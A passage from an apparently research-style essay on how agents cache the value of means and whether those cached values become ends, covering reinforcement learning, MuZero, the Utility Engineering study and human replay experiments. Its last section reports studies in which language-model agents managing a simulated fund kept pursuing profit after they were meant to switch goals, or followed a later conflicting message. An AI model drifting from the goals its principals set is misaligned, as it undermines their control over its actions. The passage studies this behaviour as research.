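A simpler account is that people's values change when they forget why they started caring about something, not when they uncover hidden goals. Suppose someone cares about Alice and Bob. When thinking about the whole country, they may translate this into a concern for the economy and store that concern to save effort. At first, the economy matters to them only because it affects Alice and Bob. An ideal agent would never forget this, but a person who thinks about the economy for years might, and could then favor growth even when it harms Alice and Bob.

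On this account, limited computation explains why the person stored the concern, but the concern becomes a new end because the person forgets its source. A full record of reasons would take a lot of memory, but even a short label could help. An agent with 1,000 stored values could label each one with the main end it serves, which would add only 1,000 entries.

People may also adopt a broader value because it answers questions that their old values left open, such as what to do when two moral rules conflict. In that case, they have changed their minds for a reason, and saving effort may have little to do with it.

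### Caching without gaining ends

The first two premises support the claim that agents with limited computation cache instrumental value. The claim that they gain new ends requires all four premises, and whether the last two hold depends on the agent's design. The table applies the argument to five designs.

| Design | What favors the cheaper method? | Does the agent ignore the reason for a stored value? | Does it gain an end? |
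|---|---|---|---|
| Value table that keeps learning | The designer's choice of method | Yes, except for conditions recorded in its states | No, if experience can correct the value |
| Planner with stored values at its search limit | The cost of searching further | Only beyond the limit | Only in the sense that a wrong value can act like one |
| Planner that checks its subgoals against its final goal | Nothing, if mistakes cost more than checks | No | No |
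| Agent with a reward for a means | Better results than with the designer's reward | Yes | Yes |
| Network trained by reinforcement | Limited capacity or a penalty for computation | Possibly, where training never made the reason matter | Possibly |

The answer is least certain for trained networks and brains. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024), Jessica Taylor argues that agents with limited rationality may not divide neatly into beliefs and values. An apparent value in the brain may resemble a learned estimate that mixes built-in preferences with experience. People can also relabel means as ends, or ends as means, while behaving much as before. For such an agent, there may be no definite point at which a stored value becomes an end.

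## Do more capable agents rely less on stored values?

A more capable agent may plan faster, predict the world better and learn more from experience. Faster planning and better predictions reduce its need for stored values, but better learning makes its stored values more worth using. Three questions help to separate these effects:

- Does the agent plan in a larger share of its decisions?
- Are its cached values more accurate?
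- Does it notice sooner when a cached value is wrong?

The answer can depend on how we measure reliance. Suppose a novice agent plans in a random half of its decisions and acts on cached values in the rest, where they lead to the wrong choice 20% of the time. An expert agent plans in a random 30% of its decisions, but its cached values lead to the wrong choice only 2% of the time. The expert acts on cached values more often, yet they lead to the wrong choice in only 1.4% of all its decisions, compared with 10% for the novice. If both agents can discover a wrong value only by planning, the expert takes longer to find one, because it takes an average of 3.3 visits to a situation to plan there for the first time, compared with 2 for the novice.

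### Cheaper planning and better learning

Whether planning is worthwhile depends on how much effort it takes and how much the agent expects to lose by using the cached value instead. Greater capability can reduce both. In the table, a wrong choice loses 10 and planning always finds the right one.

| Agent | Chance the cached choice is wrong | Expected loss from using it | Cost of planning | Better method |
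|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 30% | 3 | 2 | Planning |
| Learns better | 5% | 0.5 | 2 | Cached value |
| Learns better and plans at half the cost | 5% | 0.5 | 1 | Cached value |
| Learns better and plans at a tenth of the cost | 5% | 0.5 | 0.2 | Planning |

More capable agents may rely less on stored values because planning will keep getting faster and better. Faster hardware shortens planning, and a more accurate world model makes its results more trustworthy. Language models that reason before answering can also give better answers on some problems when they use more computation, which gives developers a reason to let them reason for longer.

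An agent that plans faster may still lose as much reward by planning. In the model of Keramati and colleagues, an agent gives up the reward it could have earned in the time it spends planning. If it plans twice as fast but also earns twice as much per unit of time, it gives up as much reward as before. Looking up a stored value also takes less computation than planning on the same hardware, so an agent that has many decisions to make still saves computation by storing values.

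Harder tasks can offset any gain in planning power. With four possible moves at each step, a thousand times more computation lets an agent look only five steps further ahead. A good search gets further by skipping unpromising moves, but if the reward is a hundred steps away, the agent will probably still need a stored value for the point where its search stops.

### Trading training for search in Hex

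Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured the amount of search that extra training can replace. He used AlphaZero's method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9. He then took versions of the 9×9 networks from different stages of training and varied the size of their search trees from 1 to 512 positions (nodes).

For each tenfold increase in training computation, a program could play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the computation during play, until the search had shrunk to a single node. At that rate, shrinking a search from 512 nodes to one would take about 200 times as much training computation.

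Jones had expected play to take much less computation than training, so he was surprised that computation in one could so easily replace computation in the other. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move for the position on the board, while training has to improve the network's play across all the positions that might come up.

Whether an agent should use more computation for training or for search therefore depends on how often it will use what it learns. Suppose training takes 1 million units of computation and each move then takes 15. Ten times as much training takes an extra 9 million units and reduces each move to 1 unit. This saves 14 units per move, so the extra training reduces total computation after about 640,000 moves. Storing more makes sense for a program that serves millions of people, but one that plays only a few games should search more.

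The minimum training computation for perfect play increased about sevenfold with each step up in board size, so a 9×9 board needed roughly 340 times as much as a 6×6 board. These figures come from small networks playing one simple game and are now mainly of historical interest. The exchange rate also assumes that the rules stay the same. If they changed, the extra training could lose its value.

### Training and sampling in language models

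Developers of language models face a similar choice. A common rule, named after the Chinchilla model of 2022, is to train on about 20 tokens of text for each parameter, or adjustable number, in the network. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), later analysis of the same fitting method suggested a ratio closer to 25. But the rule covers only the computation used in training, and a larger network also needs more computation every time someone uses it.

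Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, included the cost of use. They considered models that make several independent attempts at a question, and counted the question as solved if at least one attempt was correct. For a model with *N* parameters, *D* tokens of training text and *k* attempts, the approximate costs are

$$C_{\text{train}} = 6ND, \qquad C_{\text{use}} = 2Nk$$

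The model also uses compute for each token it writes. With a budget of 140 billion operations per token, a model with 70 billion parameters can make one attempt, while a model with 1 billion parameters can make 70.

If each attempt has probability *p* of being correct, the chance of at least one success is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

With *p* = 5% and 70 attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is about 97%. But a model can also average 5% by getting half the questions right 10% of the time and never getting the other half right. In that case, 70 attempts will solve only about half the questions. Roberts and colleagues therefore included this variation in difficulty in one of their two forecasting methods.

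The researchers fitted both methods to 106 models with 5 million to 901 million parameters, tested on eight tasks. The models that were optimal under both methods were much smaller, and trained on far more text per parameter, than those that follow the Chinchilla rule. The researchers then trained models of this kind, which outperformed Chinchilla-style models given the same amount of computation. The advantage remained after further training on examples of good answers.

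In these results, stored knowledge remains necessary even with extra computation at the moment of use. The best system makes more attempts, but each attempt comes from a network that has had more training for its size. The study set separate budgets for training and use, so it doesn't measure how much of one can replace the other, as Jones did. Independent attempts also differ from planning, because the model doesn't have to predict consequences. All the tested models had fewer than 1 billion parameters, so applying the forecasts to the largest current models requires a long extrapolation.

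A system that makes many attempts also needs a way to choose among them. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) analyzes a simplified mathematical model in which a reward model scores the attempts. It concludes that extra attempts help more than extra training when the reward model is good and the task is easy enough, but that this advantage shrinks as the task gets harder.

The reward model's scores are stored judgments, so more computation can make a system depend on them more. Suppose a reward model gives its highest score to a kind of bad answer that makes up 2% of the candidates. A system that makes one attempt has a 2% chance of producing such an answer. With 100 attempts, the chance of at least one is about 87%, and the reward model may then select it.

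### How language models rate means and ends

Larger language models may also have more accurate stored values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models rate a situation according to what it is likely to lead to. They asked each model to choose between pairs of described situations, then gave each situation the numerical score, or utility, that best predicted the model's choices.

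For this test, the researchers designed 20 small processes, each with two starting states and two final states. In one, a worker either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and then either gets promoted or burns out and leaves. The worker gets promoted 70% of the time after working hard and 20% of the time otherwise.

Suppose a model gives promotion a utility of 1 and burning out a utility of 0. If it values hard work only for its likely results, hard work should have a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, and not working hard should have 0.2. The researchers looked for the final-state rewards that best explained all four utilities in this way, and called the remaining mismatch the "instrumentality loss".

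The loss fell as models became more capable, measured by their scores on the MMLU exam. The trend was clear but far from perfect, with a correlation of about −0.56. When the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely, the loss was much higher and no longer fell with capability.

This last result has two possible explanations. The models may have learned from text that hard work tends to go with success, and stored a favorable rating for it. Or they may rate hard work highly because they connect it to promotion. Under either explanation, larger models should fit realistic probabilities better, and the fit should be poor if the researchers change the probabilities in their calculation but the model rates hard work as before.

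A model that works out the value of hard work from its consequences should lower its rating when it learns that hard work now prevents promotion, but a model using a stored rating might not. If the models were given the unrealistic probabilities and didn't change their ratings, the result would favor stored ratings. If they weren't given those probabilities, they had no reason to change their ratings, and the poor fit would show only that the researchers' method can't make just any set of probabilities match the ratings.

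The study's standard question gives the model only two descriptions and asks which it prefers, which makes the second possibility more likely. A more decisive test would be to describe a company where hard work leads to burnout, then ask the model to rate hard work there.

Mazeika and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that larger models value some situations as a "means to an end". They suggest that the models' utilities are in some cases based on causal links between outcomes, and that the improving fit is a sign that goal-directed planning is emerging.

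The experiment is weaker evidence for the claim about planning than for the claim that the ratings reflect likely consequences. The corridor agent never plans, yet its table of 8.1, 9 and 10 would also fit a value function perfectly. A model that liked hard work for its own sake, to just the right degree, could also produce a good fit. The experiment does suggest that larger models' ratings match the usual consequences more accurately.

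Another result from the study supports the same conclusion. The utility of "a Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances of winning. Larger models came closer to this equality, even when the researchers didn't state the chances. The models were from 2024 or earlier. Even the largest chose their highest-rated option in only slightly more than 60% of open-ended questions, so the ratings are an imperfect guide to what a model will do.

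### Expertise and planning in people

Psychologists have long debated whether experts are better because they recognize more patterns or because they search further ahead. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) used a game in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4×9 board and try to get four in a row. The game is simple to learn but has about 12 quadrillion possible unfinished positions.

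The researchers fitted a computer model to each player's moves. The model rates positions by the patterns of pieces on the board, searches ahead from the most promising moves and sometimes overlooks a pattern. The researchers could then estimate separately how far ahead players planned, how often they overlooked a pattern and how accurately they rated patterns.

Thirty people played five sessions each, and their playing strength rose by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights. The pattern ratings, which correspond most closely to cached values, became slightly less accurate, which lowered playing strength by about 7 points. Players also moved faster in the later sessions, so the deeper planning didn't come simply from taking more time.

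In data from a mobile app, unlike in the laboratory, the pattern ratings became more accurate with experience. Planning depth also increased in this sample of 1,000 users who had played at least 100 games. The laboratory players may have had little room for improvement, because their ratings were more accurate at the start than the app users' ratings. Practice can therefore increase planning and improve stored values at the same time.

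The players planned an estimated four to six moves ahead, and they still needed to rate the positions they reached. Deeper planning can therefore mean using stored values more often. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* includes a simulated expert based on the same research. It expands its search 636 times to choose a move, looking about five moves ahead. Because it calculates the value of every legal move at each expansion, it uses its stored ratings many more times than a player who picks a move by instinct, even though it plans much more.

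More planning doesn't guarantee better decisions. When van Opheusden and colleagues gave 30 players 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, the players planned further with more time but didn't play better. According to the fitted model, they also overlooked more patterns at the longest time limit, which canceled out the benefit of planning further.

People also plan less when their minds are occupied. *The Curse of Planning* (Otto, Gershman and colleagues, 2013) found that people relied less on planning and more on model-free learning in trials where a second task was more demanding. A person who can plan well may therefore fall back on stored values when another task demands attention.

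*Of goals and habits* interprets this result as a sign that planning depends on working memory, the ability to keep information in mind while using it. Mental load also affects choices in at least one other task. The paper describes a study by Worthy and Maddox in which a memory task made people rely less on the simple rule of repeating a choice after a win and switching after a loss, and more on learning from accumulated rewards.

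Individual differences fit the same account. Schad, Jünger and colleagues (2014), in *Processing speed enhances model-based over model-free reinforcement learning*, linked faster mental processing to more planning in people with high working memory. Practice might also reduce the mental resources planning needs, as the title of *Model-Based Reasoning in Humans Becomes Automatic with Training* suggests. If so, a trained person could keep planning under a mental load that would make a beginner rely on stored values.

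### Noticing that a stored value is wrong

An agent that plans further ahead or has more accurate values won't necessarily find its remaining mistakes sooner. Even if its world model already includes a change, that information helps only if the agent uses the model when it makes the decision.

Accurate stored values can make an agent less likely to plan. Suppose planning reduces reward by 0.5 and a wrong choice reduces it by 10. A novice agent whose stored values have been wrong 20% of the time expects to lose 2 by relying on them, so it plans. An expert agent whose stored values have been wrong 2% of the time expects to lose only 0.2, so it doesn't. If someone has just removed the prize from a room and both agents' world models include this fact, the novice uses its model and stays away, while the expert follows its stored value and walks in.

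The expert could avoid this mistake if it recognized when its past record is a poor guide. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* describes proposals that people perform well with limited resources because they are good at deciding when and how to think. As its title indicates, players' thinking time reflects how much they stand to gain from thinking. An agent with this skill might rely on stored values for most decisions but plan when those values are likely to be wrong.

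It is less clear whether this skill extends to changes the agent has never encountered. Arbital's argument that a superintelligence would notice when a means no longer serves its end depends on the agent examining its own subgoals. High performance on a fixed task is weak evidence that an agent can do this, since it can perform well without ever questioning a stored value.

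## Recomputing stored values to keep means tied to ends

An agent's stored values can be out of date even after its world model has been updated to include the removal of the prize. Planning at every decision would keep the agent from acting on those old values, but it would take time. The agent can instead recompute its stored values in advance, while it is resting or waiting, using its current rewards and world model. This is called revaluation. At the next decision, the agent can still quickly look up a stored value, which now reflects what it has learned.

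### Learning from imagined steps

In 1990, Richard Sutton proposed a design called Dyna that works this way. *Retrospective Revaluation in Sequential Decision Making* (Gershman, Markman and Otto, 2014) describes a Dyna agent as choosing every action from its stored values and using its model only to train those values. Between real steps, the agent picks a remembered state and action, uses the model to predict the reward and next state, and updates the stored value as if it had taken that step.

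Suppose the fully trained corridor agent reads a notice that the prize is gone, so its model now predicts a reward of 0 at the door. With a step size of 1, an imagined step from the door lowers the door's value from 10 to 0. Updating the key then gives it a value of 0.9 × 0 = 0, and updating the entrance does the same. These three updates correct the whole table without the agent having to walk the corridor.

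If the agent imagines the corridor in forward order, its first two updates change nothing, because the entrance still leads to a key worth 9 and the key still leads to a door worth 10. It needs three passes, or nine updates, to correct all three values.

| | Entrance | Holding the key | At the open door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any update | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |
| Backward order, 3 updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |
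| Forward order, 3 updates | 8.1 | 9 | 0 |
| Forward order, 6 updates | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Forward order, 9 updates | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In a corridor with 100 states, backward order would take 100 updates and forward order 10,000. Picking states at random would also take 10,000 on average, because the agent would wait about 100 draws for each state it needed next.

In 1993, Andrew Moore and Christopher Atkeson published prioritized sweeping, a method for finding a good order for the updates. As Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) explain in *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, a surprise at one state may also affect the value of the states that lead there. The agent therefore keeps a list of states to update and puts those with the largest expected change first. When the door's value falls by 10, the key goes to the top of the list with an expected change of 9. If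 the value of a coin in a side room also drops from 4 to 3.9, the state before it has an expected change of only 0.09 and can wait.

### Gain and need

A large change in a stored value doesn't always matter to the agent. Mattar and Daw (2018), in *Prioritized memory access explains planning and hippocampal replay*, propose that an agent should rank its memories by how much extra reward it would earn from replaying them:

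$$\text{worth of an update} = \text{gain} \times \text{need}$$

Gain is the extra reward the agent can expect from a state because the update changes what it does there. Need is how often the agent expects to visit that state, with later visits discounted.

Suppose someone removes the prizes from three buildings, so that the value of heading for the key falls by the same amount in each:

- The agent is standing at the entrance of the first building, where it could take a coin worth 4 instead. The gain is 4 and the need is 1, so the update is worth 4.
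- The second building has a coin worth 9, but the agent expects only 0.2 discounted visits there, so the update is worth 1.8.
- The third building has nothing else to choose. The update is worth 0, however wrong the stored value is.

Prioritized sweeping would rank the three updates equally, but the gain-and-need rule would leave the third building's value stale, which does no harm until someone puts a coin there.

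The agent has to estimate the gain before it does the computation, as with the value of planning. Ranking updates one at a time can also mislead it. The agent has only one possible action at the open door, so correcting the door's value gains nothing by itself, but the agent can't correct the entrance's value without that update.

### Replay and changed choices in people

Gershman and colleagues tested whether people revalue earlier choices in this way. Participants first learned that picture A led to a green or blue screen and picture B to the other. They then chose between A, which immediately paid 2 cents, and B, which immediately paid 1 cent, without going on to the next screen. Nearly all came to prefer A. Next they saw only the second screens and learned that the one after B paid 10 or 25 cents, while the one after A paid 1 or 2. Finally, they chose between A and B ten more times without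 seeing the results.

Some participants had to count high-pitched tones while they learned about the second screens, which left them less attention for using a model. The table shows how often participants chose B before and after that stage.

| Experiment | Condition while learning about the second screens | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (119 people) | No counting, 30 trials | 12% | 56% |
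| 1 | Counting, 30 trials | 11% | 41% |
| 2 (172 people) | No counting, 30 trials | 12% | 53% |
| 2 | Counting, 30 trials | 13% | 33% |
| 2 | No counting, 50 trials | 11% | 45% |
| 2 | Counting, 50 trials | 10% | 54% |
| 3 (106 people) | Counting, 30 trials, no rest | 12% | 40% |
| 3 | Counting, 30 trials, then 3 minutes of rest with music | 11% | 54% |

Counting reduced the switch to B, but extra trials or a short rest offset this. The rest gave participants no new information, so its effect fits Dyna particularly well. If people had instead worked out the answer during the final choices, counting tones during those choices should have interfered. In two further experiments with 132 people, counting then made no detectable difference, and the data favored no effect by factors of about 4 and 5.

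Switching to B was a mistake. Participants in the final stage earned only the immediate rewards, which were still 2 cents for A and 1 cent for B, so a planner who understood this would have stayed with A. If the Dyna explanation is right, replay had updated B's value without recording that B was worth choosing only if the second screen followed. Some participants may have misunderstood the task, although those in one of the last two experiments were told explicitly that second-screen choices would not affect their earnings. Gershman and colleagues also acknowledge that other versions of planning or model-free learning could probably reproduce the results.

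Momennejad and colleagues scanned the brains of 24 people to look for the replay itself. Participants learned a two-step game in which they explored buildings to steal money. They then saw only the second-step rooms, and in half of the blocks the rewards there changed so that the other first choice became better. This stage included three 30-second rests. One step used pictures of faces and the other used pictures of scenes, so the researchers could use a classifier to look for signs that a resting participant was recalling the first step.

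When the rewards had changed, people with more of this activity switched their first choice more often (a rank correlation of 0.54). In blocks where nothing relevant had changed, the correlation was −0.13. Replay was also strongest in the first rest after the change, when prediction errors were largest. But the classifier could only tell faces from scenes, and a correlation across 24 people can't show that replay caused the new choices.

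*The roles of online and offline replay in planning* reports a similar result from magnetic recordings of brain activity. After participants learned that the rewards had changed, they rested, and their brains replayed the steps they later chose. Only 14% of their most frequent steps were the same as before the change.

But not all replay is revaluation. Wimmer, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinct replay signatures for prospective decision-making and memory preservation*, found that people replayed possible future paths more before a choice when planning was more useful. After seeing the result, they tended to replay paths they had visited less often recently, which suggests that this replay was preserving memories. *A unifying account of replay as context-driven memory reactivation* argues that replay mainly follows the principles of memory and needn't serve to improve behavior, citing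 experiments in which animals replayed routes that didn't match their preferences.

### Fresh search on old records

DeepMind's MuZero, which searches with a learned model, trains its network on records of past play. Each record includes the moves that the search recommended at the time, and these recommendations become outdated as the network improves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes a variant called MuZero Reanalyze, which returns to recorded situations and runs the search again with the latest network. The new recommendations serve as the policy targets in 80% of training updates. The variant also recomputes its value targets:

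$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^{n} v^-_{t+n}$$

Here the *u* terms are the recorded rewards, *v*⁻ is an estimate from a recent version of the network, and *n* is 5 steps. Reanalyze draws 2 training samples per recorded state, compared with 0.1 in the original system, so it learns much more from the same experience.

*Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning by Planning with a Learned Model* (2021) showed that an agent can also use the method to learn from existing records alone. *ReZero* (2024) separates the recomputation from the training steps to make it more flexible and efficient. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents recomputation as one of the main reasons systems like MuZero need relatively little data.

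Reanalyze corrects targets that are outdated because the network has improved, but not those that are outdated because the world has changed. In the corridor, an old record contains a reward of 0 for walking from the key to the door and 10 for taking the prize. The recomputed target for the key is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, even if the network already predicts that the room is empty. Until the designers delete such records or rewrite their rewards, recomputing will keep teaching the network the old value. Full replay buffers caused the same problem for PlaNet and DreamerV2.

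### Bold and cautious agents

Revaluation takes time, so an agent also has to decide how often to do it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in the 1980s that people form intentions partly because they can't deliberate all the time. Someone who intends to catch the nine o'clock train normally stops asking whether to go. They work out how to reach the station and turn down a meeting at nine. They would still skip the train for a good enough reason, so catching it has not become an end. But until they reconsider, they plan around the intention without questioning it, much as they would plan around an end.

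In *Introducing The Tileworld* (1990), Pollack and Ringuette presented a simulated world for testing such strategies, where a robot acts in an environment that changes unpredictably. They expected the best strategy to depend largely on the environment. In 1991, David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in which an agent scored points by reaching holes that appeared and disappeared on a grid. A bold agent finished its current plan before reconsidering, while a cautious one reconsidered at every opportunity. Bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because cautious ones spent time on checks that rarely changed their plans, but cautious agents did better when it changed quickly, as long as planning didn't take too long.

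A calculation for a longer corridor shows the same pattern. Suppose the prize is ten steps away and may disappear during any step. The bold agent always walks all ten steps. The cautious agent checks after each step and starts a new trip if the prize is gone. Both are equally likely to reach the prize on any given trip, so the agent with shorter trips collects more prizes in the same amount of time. The table gives the average trip length, in the time it takes to walk one step.

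| Chance per step that the prize disappears | Bold agent | Cautious agent, check takes 0.1 | Cautious agent, check takes 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 10.5 | 19.1 |
| 10% | 10 | 7.2 | 13.0 |
| 20% | 10 | 4.9 | 8.9 |

When the prize rarely disappears, boldness is better even if checks are quick. When it disappears 10% of the time, the better choice depends on how long a check takes. At 20%, caution is better whether checks are quick or slow.

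An agent that heard an alarm whenever the prize disappeared would beat both, with trips of 9.6, 6.5 and 4.5. Ideally, an agent would deliberate only when doing so would change its intentions. It can't know in advance when that will happen, but it can watch for events that affect the end. To do that, it needs at least a label connecting the key to the prize. Otherwise, it won't recognize news about the prize as a reason to reconsider the key.

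### Errors that revaluation can't remove

Recomputing from an outdated model can undo what an agent has just learned. Suppose the corridor agent uses a step size of 0.5 and finds the room empty, so the door's value falls from 10 to 5. If its model still predicts a reward of 10, ten imagined steps at the door raise the value back to 9.995. This would happen if the model averaged a thousand earlier trips, but not if it stored only the latest result.

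The agent also has to discover the change before its model can include it. One version of Dyna in Sutton's 1990 work adds a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried for a long time. The corridor agent described earlier gave up the key for a coin worth 4, which left the key's stored value at 2.81. Suppose the bonus is 0.1 times the square root of the number of trips since the agent last tried the key. Heading for the key is worth 0.9 × 2.81 = 2.53 without the bonus, so the agent would try it again after 216 trips. It would then find out if someone had put the prize back.

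Russek and colleagues note that without enough time for replay, Dyna works no better than ordinary model-free learning, even if its model is correct. They note the same problem in truly new situations. An agent that plans at the moment of decision can handle those situations if its model covers them.

Revaluation also requires the agent to still have a record of the end. A network that has only copied a planner's routes has no rewards from which to recompute values. An agent that has kept the goal "get the key" but lost the record of the prize can still recompute its routes to the key, so it may become more efficient at fetching a useless key.

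Recomputing stored values doesn't correct a mistake in the agent's record of the end. For example, if a learned reward wrongly rewards the agent for holding the key, the recomputed values will include that mistake every time.

### Language-model agents after an instrumental phase

A language-model agent usually has a record of its end goal, because its instructions remain in the text it reads before each action. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents return to that goal after pursuing a means to it. They were looking for early signs of what they call intrinsification, in which a system permanently adopts an instrumental goal.

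Their agents each managed a simulated investment fund. The researchers gave each agent the final goal of minimizing the emissions of the companies in its portfolio, but told it to maximize profit first, until the fund reached $5 billion. The agent had to notice by itself when the fund reached that amount, then buy low-emission stocks and sell the others. The researchers varied the length of the profit phase and scored the ten quarters after it.

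Claude 3.5 Sonnet returned to the original goal almost perfectly, even after 64 quarters of pursuing profit. The other three models (Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini) drifted substantially, and drifted more after longer profit phases. They were worse at selling the old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

The agents drifted much less when the researchers replaced the profit phase with equally long filler text, so the drift probably didn't occur just because a long history made them lose track of their instructions. When the researchers instead replaced the agents' past responses with random sentences, drift grew with the number of such examples. This suggests that the agents were partly copying their own earlier behavior, although most of the correlations behind this explanation were not statistically significant.

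In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and swapped the two goals, so that agents minimized emissions first and then maximized profit. The newer models consistently recognized when to switch, and most drifted little afterward. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were exceptions.

In a harder version, each model took over from GPT-4o mini ten quarters after the switch should have happened. When the first phase had lasted 32 quarters, only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the right goal within ten more quarters. Most of the others identified the goal correctly and invested new money for profit, but kept the old environmental stocks. That looks more like inertia than a new end, since an agent that had come to value low emissions for their own sake would presumably have bought more of those stocks. In a different task, a simulated emergency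 room where agents put a queue of patients in order, most models returned fully to the right goal.

Stating the goal more forcefully helps in some settings. Arike and colleagues told the agent that it had only one goal and should ignore the other, which greatly reduced drift when news articles and emails pressed the agent to change course. But the instructions in the profit-first test were always this forceful, and three of the four models still drifted. Menon and colleagues found that explicitly telling agents to reinvest their existing stocks as well as their new budget made a large difference to GPT-5-mini after it took over from a drifting agent, but little difference to most other models.

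These instructions all came at the start, so a more direct test would repeat the original goal just after the instrumental phase ends. Some indirect evidence suggests this could help. GPT-4o mini drifted less when it continued from a profit phase written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet than from its own, though the differences were usually not significant. Claude's reasoning may have kept the final goal in view.

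In another experiment, Menon and colleagues gave models a goal in the system prompt, then a user message that stated the opposite goal. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini kept to the original goal in every run, but the Gemini 2.5 Flash models and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually followed the later message. A late reminder might bring such models back to their original goal, but a late message with a different goal could just as easily lead them away from it.
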